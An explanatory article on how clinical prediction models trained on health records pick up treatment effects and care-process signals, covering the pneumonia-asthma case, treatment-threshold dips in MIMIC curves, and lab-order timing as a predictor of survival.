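# How clinical prediction models learn spurious correlations from records of care, and how to detect them

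## What a prediction model learns from records of care

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease now or that some event will happen within a set time. Doctors use these models to decide whom to test, monitor or treat. For example, the British model QRISK uses a person's body mass index, blood pressure, smoking status and other risk factors to estimate their chance of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* reports that guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommend that doctors consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 10%.

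Developers mostly build these models from the records that hospitals and practices keep while caring for patients. Those patients were already receiving tests and treatment, so a model trained on their records learns the effects of both.

### Training and testing

For each past patient i, developers fix a moment of prediction. They collect the inputs xᵢ, meaning the facts available at that moment, and the label yᵢ, the recorded outcome that the model should predict (say, 1 for death within 30 days and 0 for survival). Training then searches for the settings θ of the model f that make the average error over all n patients as small as possible:

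θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss L measures the error in each prediction. With squared error, a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.81 if the patient dies and 0.01 if the patient lives. With either squared error or the logarithmic loss common for yes-or-no outcomes, the prediction that minimises average loss for any set of inputs is the share of patients with those inputs who had the outcome, regardless of why they had it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in hospital data, minimising average error does not separate clues to a patient's physical condition from traces of what clinicians had already concluded.

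Developers then test the model on patients left out of training. They usually choose these patients at random, so the training and test patients come from the same hospitals, with the same doctors and habits. External validation is stricter because it uses patients from a hospital or period that supplied none of the training data.

A common measure of success in this field is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who lived. These patients form six pairs of one who died and one who lived. The patient who died has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

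Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event, and if 20 do, the model underestimates risk. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example would leave it at 0.83. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe a validation study of two million British patients in which two models of cardiovascular risk had nearly the same AUROC, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. With a 20% threshold for intervention, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011.

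Both measures compare predictions with what happened to the patients in the data, under the care those patients received. A model can do well on both and still mislead a doctor who is deciding what care to give.

### Illness and care in the same record

An electronic health record "reflects complex processes aside from the patient's physiological state" (Hripcsak and Albers, 2012, *Next-generation phenotyping of electronic health records*). *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) gives examples. The date beside a diabetes code is the day a physician made the diagnosis, which may be long after the disease began. A patient's raised white-cell count goes undetected unless a physician orders the test. Financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, which does not necessarily mean that more people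 had become depressed.

A care-process feature is an input that records what clinicians did, such as an order, a charge or a transfer, rather than the patient's bodily state. Agniel and colleagues rightly object to treating such features as noise, because doctors order tests for reasons and the orders therefore carry real information about who is ill. A single order may reflect what an experienced clinician noticed at the bedside but never wrote down, which makes it an excellent input for a model trained only for accuracy.

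Care affects the label too. If researchers date the onset of an infection by the first dose of antibiotic, their label partly records a doctor's decision. Treatment also changes the outcome itself. A patient saved by prompt treatment appears in the data as a survivor, just like a patient who was never in danger.

A treatment policy is the rule or habit, written or unwritten, by which clinicians decide who receives which test or treatment. Because clinicians consider the patient's condition when they choose, comparisons between treated and untreated patients are prone to confounding, the distortion that arises when a common cause affects both a treatment (or feature) and the outcome. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild cases. Patients who take it will do better than the rest even if the drug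 does nothing. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Older patients are less likely to get surgery, and age also affects survival, so age confounds the comparison. A genetic variant that affects survival does not confound it if doctors did not know about the variant when they chose the treatment.

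### Two meanings of "risk"

Suppose a screen shows that a patient's risk of death is 8%. That could mean 8% if doctors treat the patient as usual, or 8% if they do nothing. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) found that for many published models it is unclear which risk the developers meant.

Write x for the inputs, A for the treatment that a patient received, a for one particular treatment, and Y for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). The risk under usual care is the chance of the outcome for patients like this one, given the treatment such patients received in the record:

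r(x) = Σₐ P(A = a | x) · E[Y | x, A = a]

The term P(A = a | x) is the treatment policy, expressed as the share of patients with inputs x who received treatment a. The term E[Y | x, A = a] is the share of those patients who then had the outcome. Multiplying the two terms for each treatment and adding the products gives the share of all patients with inputs x who had the outcome, which is what a model is ordinarily trained to estimate.

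The risk under a stated treatment is the chance of the outcome if the patient were given, or denied, a specified treatment:

r_a(x) = E[Yᵃ | x]

Here Yᵃ is the outcome that would follow if the patient received treatment a, whatever the doctors in the record actually did, so the quantity no longer depends on their treatment policy. For treatment that extends over time, *Prediction under interventions* (2023) defines this quantity as the probability, given the predictors, that the event occurs before a chosen time horizon if the patient follows a specified treatment strategy from the start.

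A patient's risk of death under usual care can be much lower than the risk without treatment. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical inputs, and chance alone decides who receives an effective treatment. Of the 900 who are treated, 45 die (5%), and of the 100 who are not, 30 die (30%). The risk under usual care is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5%, while the risk without treatment is 30%. Suppose there is also a group of milder cases, none of whom are treated and 10% of whom die. A perfectly calibrated model will rank the milder cases as being at higher risk, which is correct as a forecast of what happens under usual care. But a hospital that used this ranking to choose who could go without treatment would first withhold it from the patients who need it most. A well-known pneumonia model came to associate asthma with a lower risk of death in this way.

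For a single treatment that doctors either give (a = 1) or withhold (a = 0), and with no confounding among patients who share the same inputs, the gap has a simple form:

r₀(x) − r(x) = P(A = 1 | x) · [r₀(x) − r₁(x)]

The gap between the risk without treatment and the risk under usual care is the share of patients treated times the benefit of treatment, here 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 percentage points. The two risks are therefore equal if nobody with those inputs gets the treatment, or if the treatment makes no difference. If everybody gets it, the risk under usual care equals the risk under treatment. The gap is widest where care is good, because an effective treatment then reaches nearly everyone who needs it.

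Van Geloven and colleagues measured such a gap in 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old beginning haemodialysis, they put the chance of death within ten years at about 43% under the transplant practice of the time. They estimate that it would have been 59–62% without transplants. The range comes from four methods, and its narrowness is only mildly reassuring because two of them assume that age and type of dialysis alone drove the decision to transplant, and the other two adjust for just three further measures of health. If surgeons favoured patients who were fitter in ways that the data missed, these estimates are too high.

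The outcomes of untreated patients in the record do not give the untreated risk r₀(x) if doctors withheld treatment from the frailest patients. Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that an estimate needs. Exchangeability means that researchers have measured and corrected for enough of the factors that influenced both treatment and outcome, which they cannot confirm from the data. Consistency means that a patient's untreated risk would be the same in a world without the treatment as it is in the real one. This would fail if people changed their habits on learning that no treatment existed. Positivity means that every kind of patient appears in the data both with and without treatment. It fails under a strict policy of treating every patient of a certain kind, because the record then contains no untreated patients of that kind. Random assignment in a trial removes confounding by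 design, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that single trials are generally too small to account for many patient characteristics.

Estimating the risk under usual care requires none of these assumptions, but the estimate carries over to new patients only while doctors keep treating each kind of patient about as often as before. QRISK3, a later version of QRISK, estimates this kind of risk. Its developers selected people who were not taking statins at the outset and ignored any statins they started later. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) use the title phrase to mean treatment that begins after the prediction and before the outcome. They observe that anyone who offers treatment because of a predicted risk implicitly takes it to be the risk without treatment. To the extent that statins work, a prediction that already includes their benefit is too low for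 that purpose, and van Geloven and colleagues warn that it could lead doctors to undertreat.

Developers could prevent much of this confusion by saying what they are predicting. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) recommends that they specify the population and care setting, the moment of use, the treatment options under consideration, and the outcome with its time horizon. Developers have not always done so. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of them, the developers did not explain how they had handled transplants.

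The risk under usual care is still a valid quantity to predict. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, call it overstated and misleading to conclude that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful, because such models are meant only to estimate the probability of an outcome given what is known about the patient. They are right about prognosis. The dialysis patient who asks about their risk over the next ten years, allowing for a possible transplant, should be told 43%. The problem arises when clinicians use a risk that assumes a treatment to decide whether to give that treatment.

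### Shortcuts and the faults they resemble

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of how models come to rely on the wrong features. It describes a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location. It could also have separated the training pictures by shape or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature.

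Location here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but lacks the information the model is meant to use. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, describe the mechanism using the training formula. If some part z of the inputs x predicts the label about as well as all of x does, a model can reduce its average error using z alone.

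A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, an association that is real in the data but does not hold under the conditions in which the model will be used. The word "spurious" is unfortunate because the correlation is not a mistake in the data. Cows in photographs do mostly stand on grass, so a model that identifies cows by the grass fails only when it is shown a cow somewhere else, such as on a beach. Similarly, patients whose doctors are worried about them really are sicker on average. Geirhos and colleagues stress that simply enlarging a dataset does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, note that authors use "shortcuts", "spurious correlations" and "confounders" for the same phenomenon. "Confounding" is better kept as the name of one cause of such correlations.

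Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the model is for. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). That order may be a good input for a model that ranks patients already under investigation, but it is a shortcut for a model meant to alert doctors before they suspect sepsis. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to evaluate a model at the stage of care where doctors will use it.

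A model overfits when it is too complex for the amount of data and captures random noise in the training patients. The noise does not recur in other patients, so the model performs worse on the held-out test. Van Calster and colleagues add that its predicted risks are too extreme. Learning a shortcut is a different fault, and the held-out test does not detect it because a random split puts the same correlation into both parts of the data.

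A random split can also fail to reveal temporal leakage, the use of information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. For example, a discharge code may help to "predict" an event earlier in the same hospital stay. Developers can find leakage by reconstructing what was visible in the record at each moment. This check would not flag the lactate order, which was already visible when the model ran. External validation may expose a shortcut if the new hospital works differently, but if both hospitals follow the same treatment policy, the correlation will hold in both and the model will appear sound.

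Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops tracking its goal once people act on it. A predicted risk that was accurate until doctors began to withhold treatment because of it would be an example. A model that relied on doctors' orders from the start would be a different case, because it would have missed its goal before anyone acted on its predictions.

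## Asthma and pneumonia: treatment mistaken for low risk

The pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death came from the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University ran in the 1990s. In 1987, pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and cost over $3 billion. The researchers wanted to find patients who could safely recover at home. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death to help doctors decide whom to admit.

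The researchers noticed the asthma pattern while they were still comparing models, and because of it they decided not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, on any patient. People sometimes retell the story incorrectly, as if a hospital had used the model and sent asthmatics home to die.

### Predicting who could go home

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) and *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the same records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The inputs included age, asthma and other chronic diseases, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted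 as a survivor.

All 14,199 patients were inpatients, but the model was meant to identify patients who could be treated at home. Both papers acknowledge this limitation. Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They considered it unethical to test this by sending patients home at random. As one alternative, they suggested a trial in which only some doctors would have access to a model. If those doctors sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other doctors' patients, that would be evidence for using the model.

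Some of the information used in these tests would also have come too late for the decision to admit a patient. The database held the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, whereas a doctor making that decision has only the findings available on arrival.

The models did well when judged on the inpatients. One program produced if-then rules, for example that a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure exceeds 47.5 is at low risk. The project's doctors wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%. Ambrosino and colleagues found a set of rules that labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients (35%) low-risk, and 15 of those 1,521 (about 1%) died.

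Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule learner learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as an input but do not print this rule, so the story relies on his later accounts. When the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatics with pneumonia probably went straight into hospital, or even into intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept their death rate down.

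Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why this ruled out the neural network. The team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they could not see what else it had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended against admitting them. The team instead used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing the weight for asthma.

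The team inferred that the network had learned the asthma pattern because two less accurate methods had found it. This was a reasonable inference, but nobody had confirmed it.

The accuracy lost to this caution depended on the data. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUROC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the 14,199 inpatients, the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on those inpatients by the share of predicted survivors who died, and found that all eight were within one percentage point of each other.

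The project kept working on neural networks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) compared 11 models on a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and a neural network predicted best. They used past records to estimate how using this network would affect the cost and quality of care, under assumptions that they said needed further study.

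### What the rule would have done

In an invented group of 2,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 have asthma. Doctors send all the patients with asthma to intensive care, and 50 of them die. If the doctors had sent them home, 200 would have died. The other 1,000 patients receive ordinary hospital care, and 100 of them die.

A model trained on these records learns a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for everyone else. Both figures are correct under usual care, and a test on new patients from the same hospitals would confirm them. But if the hospitals ran short of beds and used the model to choose the lower-risk half of their patients for treatment at home, they would send home the asthmatics, and 200 of them would die instead of 50.

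To make that decision, the hospitals needed to know the risk for asthmatics at home, which was 20%. They could not estimate it from these records because no asthmatic in them went home, which violates the positivity assumption. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana describes a similar case of a hospital where every patient with certain kinds of heart disease receives a daily baby aspirin.

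As Caruana points out, an insurer could still use the 5% figure, because setting aside money for future care requires predicting how many patients will survive under the care they actually receive. Asthma is a shortcut only when the model helps decide who gets that care.

### Seeing the asthma term

Two decades after the project, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 inpatients, 1,542 of whom (10.86%) had died. They used the same 46 inputs as the earlier study and the same split of 9,847 training and 4,352 test patients, but trained a generalised additive model, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. Researchers call this a "glass-box" model because a person can inspect each contribution separately.

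The contributions are in log odds. If p is the risk of death, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9 and log odds of about −2.2. The model is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone, and fⱼ is a curve showing what input j contributes at each of its values. In ordinary logistic regression every fⱼ is a straight line, but an additive model allows any shape. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other, such as cancer and age. In this model, cancer adds most to the risk of the youngest patients.

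The training works roughly as follows:

1. The program starts by predicting the same risk for every patient.
2. It takes one input, say age, and fits a very small decision tree that uses age alone to reduce the errors in the predictions.
3. It does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then goes round again many times, making a small correction at each step.
4. It adds up all the trees that used age to get the age curve, all the trees that used asthma to get the asthma curve, and so on.
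5. It looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining errors and adds the most useful ones. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

Caruana and colleagues retrained the model on 100 random resamples of the training patients and used the variation between the results to draw error bars around each curve.

They also shifted each curve so that it averaged zero over the training patients, so values above zero raise a patient's predicted risk and values below zero lower it. The age curve runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about +0.35 for patients 85 and over. This difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8.

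The asthma curve has only two points, one for patients with asthma and one for patients without. Caruana and colleagues saw at once that the point for asthma was below zero when it should have been above. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) later fitted additive models to the same data and found that asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, after adjustment for the other inputs.

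That is a much smaller effect than in the invented example. It would lower a risk of 10% to about 8.2%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log odds, which more than doubles the odds of death. A model with the asthma term would therefore still have flagged most severely ill asthmatics as high risk. The danger was to asthmatics near the cut-off for admission, because the term could have moved them into the low-risk group.

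Lengerich and colleagues found that two other chronic conditions were also associated with lower odds of death, by more than 30% for a history of chest pain and by 18% for chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues had seen both patterns in 2015 and suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody on the original project knew of that pattern.

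The additive models were also at least as accurate on the test patients as the less readable methods that Caruana and colleagues tried:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a sequence of trees, each correcting the last) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

These are small differences in a test set with 451 deaths. Part of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression comes from how the inputs were prepared. The logistic model used ranges that doctors had chosen for each measurement, such as ages 69 to 72, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when Caruana and colleagues gave it the same ranges. The table does support their main claim that a readable model need not be less accurate on data of this kind.

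However, correcting the asthma term would, if anything, lower the AUROC slightly, because the random split put the same pattern into the test set.

### Was it the treatment?

Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that asthmatics with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to lower their risk below that of other patients. In Caruana's more guarded 2017 account, the doctors say that most asthmatics were "probably" admitted at once, "or possibly even" sent to intensive care. None of these papers tests the explanation, and admission to intensive care is not among the 46 inputs.

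Everyone in the data was an inpatient, so hospital admission alone cannot explain the pattern. The asthmatics must have differed from the other patients in some other way, perhaps by receiving more intensive treatment after admission.

Another possible explanation, which Caruana mentions, is that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and may seek help sooner when it gets worse. Their pneumonia would then be less advanced when treatment began, and they would do better even with the same hospital care.

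Doctors may also have admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that pneumonia is equally dangerous with and without asthma, and that treatment is the same for everyone. In each group of 1,000, half have mild cases, of whom 2% die, and half have severe cases, of whom 18% die. Doctors admit all the asthmatics as a precaution but only the severe cases among the others. Among the admitted patients, the death rate is then 10% for asthmatics and 18% for the rest. A model trained on these patients' records would wrongly attribute part of that difference to asthma unless it had perfect measures of severity.

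A fourth possibility is that the result reflects how the data were coded. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database did not distinguish a normal finding from one the medical record did not mention. A patient too confused on arrival to report a history of asthma could therefore be recorded as not having it. If that happened often, the sickest asthmatics would have ended up in the comparison group. The same problem could affect the data on chest pain and chronic lung disease.

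The two explanations imply different corrections. In a model for admission decisions, the asthma term should be well above zero if intensive care kept the asthmatics alive, but close to zero if doctors had simply admitted milder cases. A first check would be to compare how often asthmatics and other patients entered intensive care, and how long each group had been ill on arrival. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned a related analysis, using the second dataset to predict outcomes separately for treatment in hospital and at home, although doctors' reasons for choosing between them would still have confounded the comparison.

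The intensive-care explanation is plausible and fits what the doctors believed about asthma. But the decision to distrust the asthma term does not depend on it, because whichever of these explanations is right, a low death rate among asthmatic inpatients does not show that asthmatics are safe at home.

### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues explain that an expert can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero, which removes it, or by redrawing the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither repair requires retraining, because each term is a separate part of the sum.

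Removing the term only partly fixes the model. In the invented example with 2,000 patients, the model would then predict a risk of about 7% for everyone, while the risk for an asthmatic at home is 20%. To redraw the term correctly, an expert would have to raise the asthmatics' log odds by about 0.8 relative to the other patients. That number has to come from a trial, other data or clinical judgement, because the hospitals' records do not contain it.

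Caruana argues against deleting asthma from the data and retraining the model, because the pattern can move to a related input. Extending the invented example, suppose that 800 of the 1,000 asthmatics wheeze but only 100 of the 1,000 other patients do, and that within each group wheezing makes no difference to survival. Without the asthma input, the training data contain 900 patients who wheeze, of whom 50 die (5.6%), and 1,100 who do not, of whom 100 die (9.1%). Wheezing now appears to protect people, and a doctor may be less likely to question this than the original pattern for asthma.

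Keeping asthma in the model during training and editing its term afterwards avoids some of this, because the asthma term can capture the pattern before an expert removes it. Other terms may still capture part of the pattern, since the pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease as separate inputs, as well as a count of each patient's diseases that includes asthma. Zeroing the asthma term leaves these terms unchanged, along with any pairwise term that involves asthma. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change the remaining curves, and they warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect.

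The method also relies on people to recognise when a curve is wrong. Asthma was an easy case because the doctors already believed it was dangerous. The researchers were unsure how to explain other curves, such as the one for age, where risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or might be an artefact of the model. They attribute a fall in risk after 100 to overfitting, though they allow that people who reach that age may be unusually robust.

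None of these papers tests whether clinicians can tell a misleading curve from one that is surprising but true. They may find it hard, because "these patients get better care" could explain almost any condition that appears to lower risk. A reviewer who accepts that explanation every time may edit out real findings, so someone should at least check it against the treatment records. Caruana and colleagues, for example, would edit the terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease only if further investigation supported their suspicion.

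Reviewers are even less likely to notice an error when the model's curve looks plausible. Suppose that intensive care in the invented example had been less effective, so that 120 asthmatics died instead of 50. The model would then learn a risk of 12% for asthmatics and 10% for the others. Asthma would appear to raise the risk, as doctors expect, so nobody would object. But asthmatics treated at home would face a risk of 20%, which the model would still underestimate. Inspection caught the asthma problem in the real data only because the pattern was strong enough to make asthma appear to lower the risk.

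### Jumps and dips at treatment thresholds

Some treatment effects are easier to recognise. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number, and Lengerich and colleagues looked for signs of these thresholds in curves of mortality risk.

An invented example shows how the marks arise. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 10% to 30% as a blood measurement rises from 2 to 6. With treatment, the risk is 12% whatever the measurement, and doctors treat everyone above 4. In the records, the risk rises to 20% at 4 and then drops to 12%. If doctors follow the rule only loosely, the share of patients treated rises gradually, and the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop. Either way, a model trained on the records will rank the sickest patients as safer than those just below the threshold. The curve also suggests that the threshold is too high,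 since treatment would lower the risk for anyone above 2.4.

Lengerich and colleagues use two tests to find such places automatically. For a jump, they replace the curve around a possible threshold with a straight line and calculate how much less probable the patients' actual outcomes become. A large drop means the data support the jump. For a hump, they search for points where the curve changes from rising to falling. They ignore valleys, because many measurements have a healthy range in the middle with danger on both sides. They resample the patients repeatedly to measure how stable each result is.

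In the pneumonia data, mortality rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, and it declines when creatinine exceeds 5 milligrams per decilitre. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, so a level that high indicates advanced kidney failure and ought to make death more likely.

They then analyzed MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital in three versions that span about three decades. They used 76,540 hospital stays from the most recent version, MIMIC-IV. In these data, the risk of death is highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 and falls sharply above 5. Two widely used severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a threshold at 3.5. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the fall in risk to continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for critically ill patients, because its use rises steeply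 at 3 and again at 6. They suggest that patients with lower creatinine might benefit from it too.

Sodium shows a similar pattern in all three versions. The risk rises as sodium goes above the healthy range, then falls once sodium reaches 150 milliequivalents per litre, where patients begin to receive more water and electrolytes. Patients above 155 have a lower recorded risk than patients at 145. A hospital that used such a model to decide who needs fluids could overlook the patients who need them most.

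Other curves changed over the years. In the oldest version, the risk of death rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, rose from 20 to 35, but much of that increase in risk disappeared in later versions. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother, while the one at 80 remained. Lengerich and colleagues attribute some of these changes to better treatment, which means that the curves partly describe how one hospital treated patients in one period.

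The evidence here is better than for asthma, because MIMIC records the treatments and Lengerich and colleagues could compare treatment use with the risk curves. But the creatinine curve fits their explanation only roughly, because risk stays at its highest between 3 and 5 even though use of the therapy first jumps at 3.

*Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients* (2026) reports a model of deaths in hospital among people whose kidneys had failed during sepsis. In this model, higher creatinine also went with a lower predicted risk. Everyone in the study had received dialysis, so differences in who received it cannot explain the association. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a low level may instead belong to a frail patient who has lost much of theirs. Selection is another possible explanation, because doctors who start dialysis at a low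 creatinine level often have some other urgent reason, and those patients may be sicker in ways that the model does not measure.

These alternatives may well contribute to the dip alongside the proposed treatment effect. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps may reflect sparse data and that only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds affect survival. Until such studies are done, the dip is good evidence that a model should not treat very high creatinine as a sign of safety, but much weaker evidence that doctors should start dialysis earlier.

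## Laboratory orders and hospital charges as predictors

In the pneumonia data, doctors' decisions probably distorted the outcome, because treatment kept some high-risk patients alive. Their decisions also affect a model's inputs. Doctors order tests when something worries them, and the record includes the order whatever the result, so a model can predict illness partly from the fact that a doctor was worried enough to order a test.

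### What an order reveals

Suppose a patient on a ward looks grey and confused at 3 a.m., and the doctor orders a blood test. The doctor may never write down how the patient looked, but the record will show the order, its hour and the time since the last test. These are care-process features, and only the test result measures the patient's body. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) observe in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that health records document what happened and when, but not why.

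In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) distinguish tests that a clinician chose for a particular patient from routine ones, such as a blood count that everyone on a ward gets. Routine orders reveal little about what a doctor suspected because they involve no judgement about the individual.

A missing test can be informative too. Missingness is informative when the absence of a value helps to predict the outcome, usually because the decision to measure depended on the patient's condition. If M is 1 when the record contains a result and 0 when it does not, and x stands for the other inputs, then missingness is informative if:

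P(Y = 1 | x, M = 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | x, M = 0)

A model can learn which patients had a test even without a list of orders. Most models need a number for every input, so developers often replace missing results with a placeholder such as −1. A model that separates −1 from all other values has learned to distinguish patients who had the test from those who didn't.

Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured how strongly the amount of data in a patient's record tracks illness. For 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia in New York, they compared the amount of data with the anaesthetist's rating of the patient's health, which does not depend on how full the record is. Patients with severe disease that constantly threatened their lives had laboratory results on about five times as many days in the previous year as healthy patients, after adjustment for age,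 sex, diagnosis and procedure. A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results. Developers who exclude patients with too little data will therefore tend to train their models on sicker people.

### A white-cell count at four in the morning

Agniel and colleagues studied all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year, 2005–06, except those over 89 or of unknown age or sex. For 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well orders and results predicted whether the record showed a patient as alive three years after that year ended.

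For example, about a third of the patients had a white-cell count, and 92.9% of them survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. Part of the gap arose because the tested patients were older. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was still associated with 45% higher odds of death, whatever the result.

Agniel and colleagues then picked one white-cell count at random for each patient who had any. As one would expect, patients with a normal count did better (94.3% survived) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%). But the timing of the test could cancel or reverse this difference:

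| Times compared | Normal count at the first time | Low count at the second time | High count at the second time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday and Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day and at least a year after the previous test | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The percentages are three-year survival rates. A patient with a normal count at 4 a.m. was more likely to die within three years than one with an abnormal count at 4 p.m.

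Agniel and colleagues explain the association between the hour of a test and survival by noting that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. That is probably only part of the explanation, because hospitals also routinely draw a lot of blood in the early morning, as Kervezee and colleagues point out. A 4 a.m. test may simply mean that the patient is in a hospital bed. When Agniel and colleagues adjusted for the clinical setting, it explained some of the association but not all of it. For some tests, the body's daily rhythms may also contribute.

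They fitted four models for each test to compare how well its timing and its results predicted survival. The first used only age, sex and race. The second added the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The third instead added the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind, and the fourth used everything. They could do this for 210 of the 272 tests, using pairs of consecutive tests. For 36 of these, neither the results nor the timing improved on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 (68%) of the remaining 174.

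The most useful single input was the interval between tests for 76 of the 210 tests, the value of the result for 56, and the hour of the day for 47. For most tests, including white-cell counts, the best model used both the results and their timing. For fibrinogen, a clotting protein, the best model used only the results.

This does not mean that doctors could do without the results, because Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, with one or two measurements of one substance, and a real model would combine many results. An order can also be a sign of good health. For 22 tests, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, patients who had the test were more likely to survive, because doctors typically order these tests at routine check-ups.

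The comparison of timing and results included only patients who had the test. It is much harder to determine how much a test's result contributes to predictive accuracy and how much the decision to order it does. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that these contributions cannot be separated using a single dataset when the decision to test depends on the quantity being measured.

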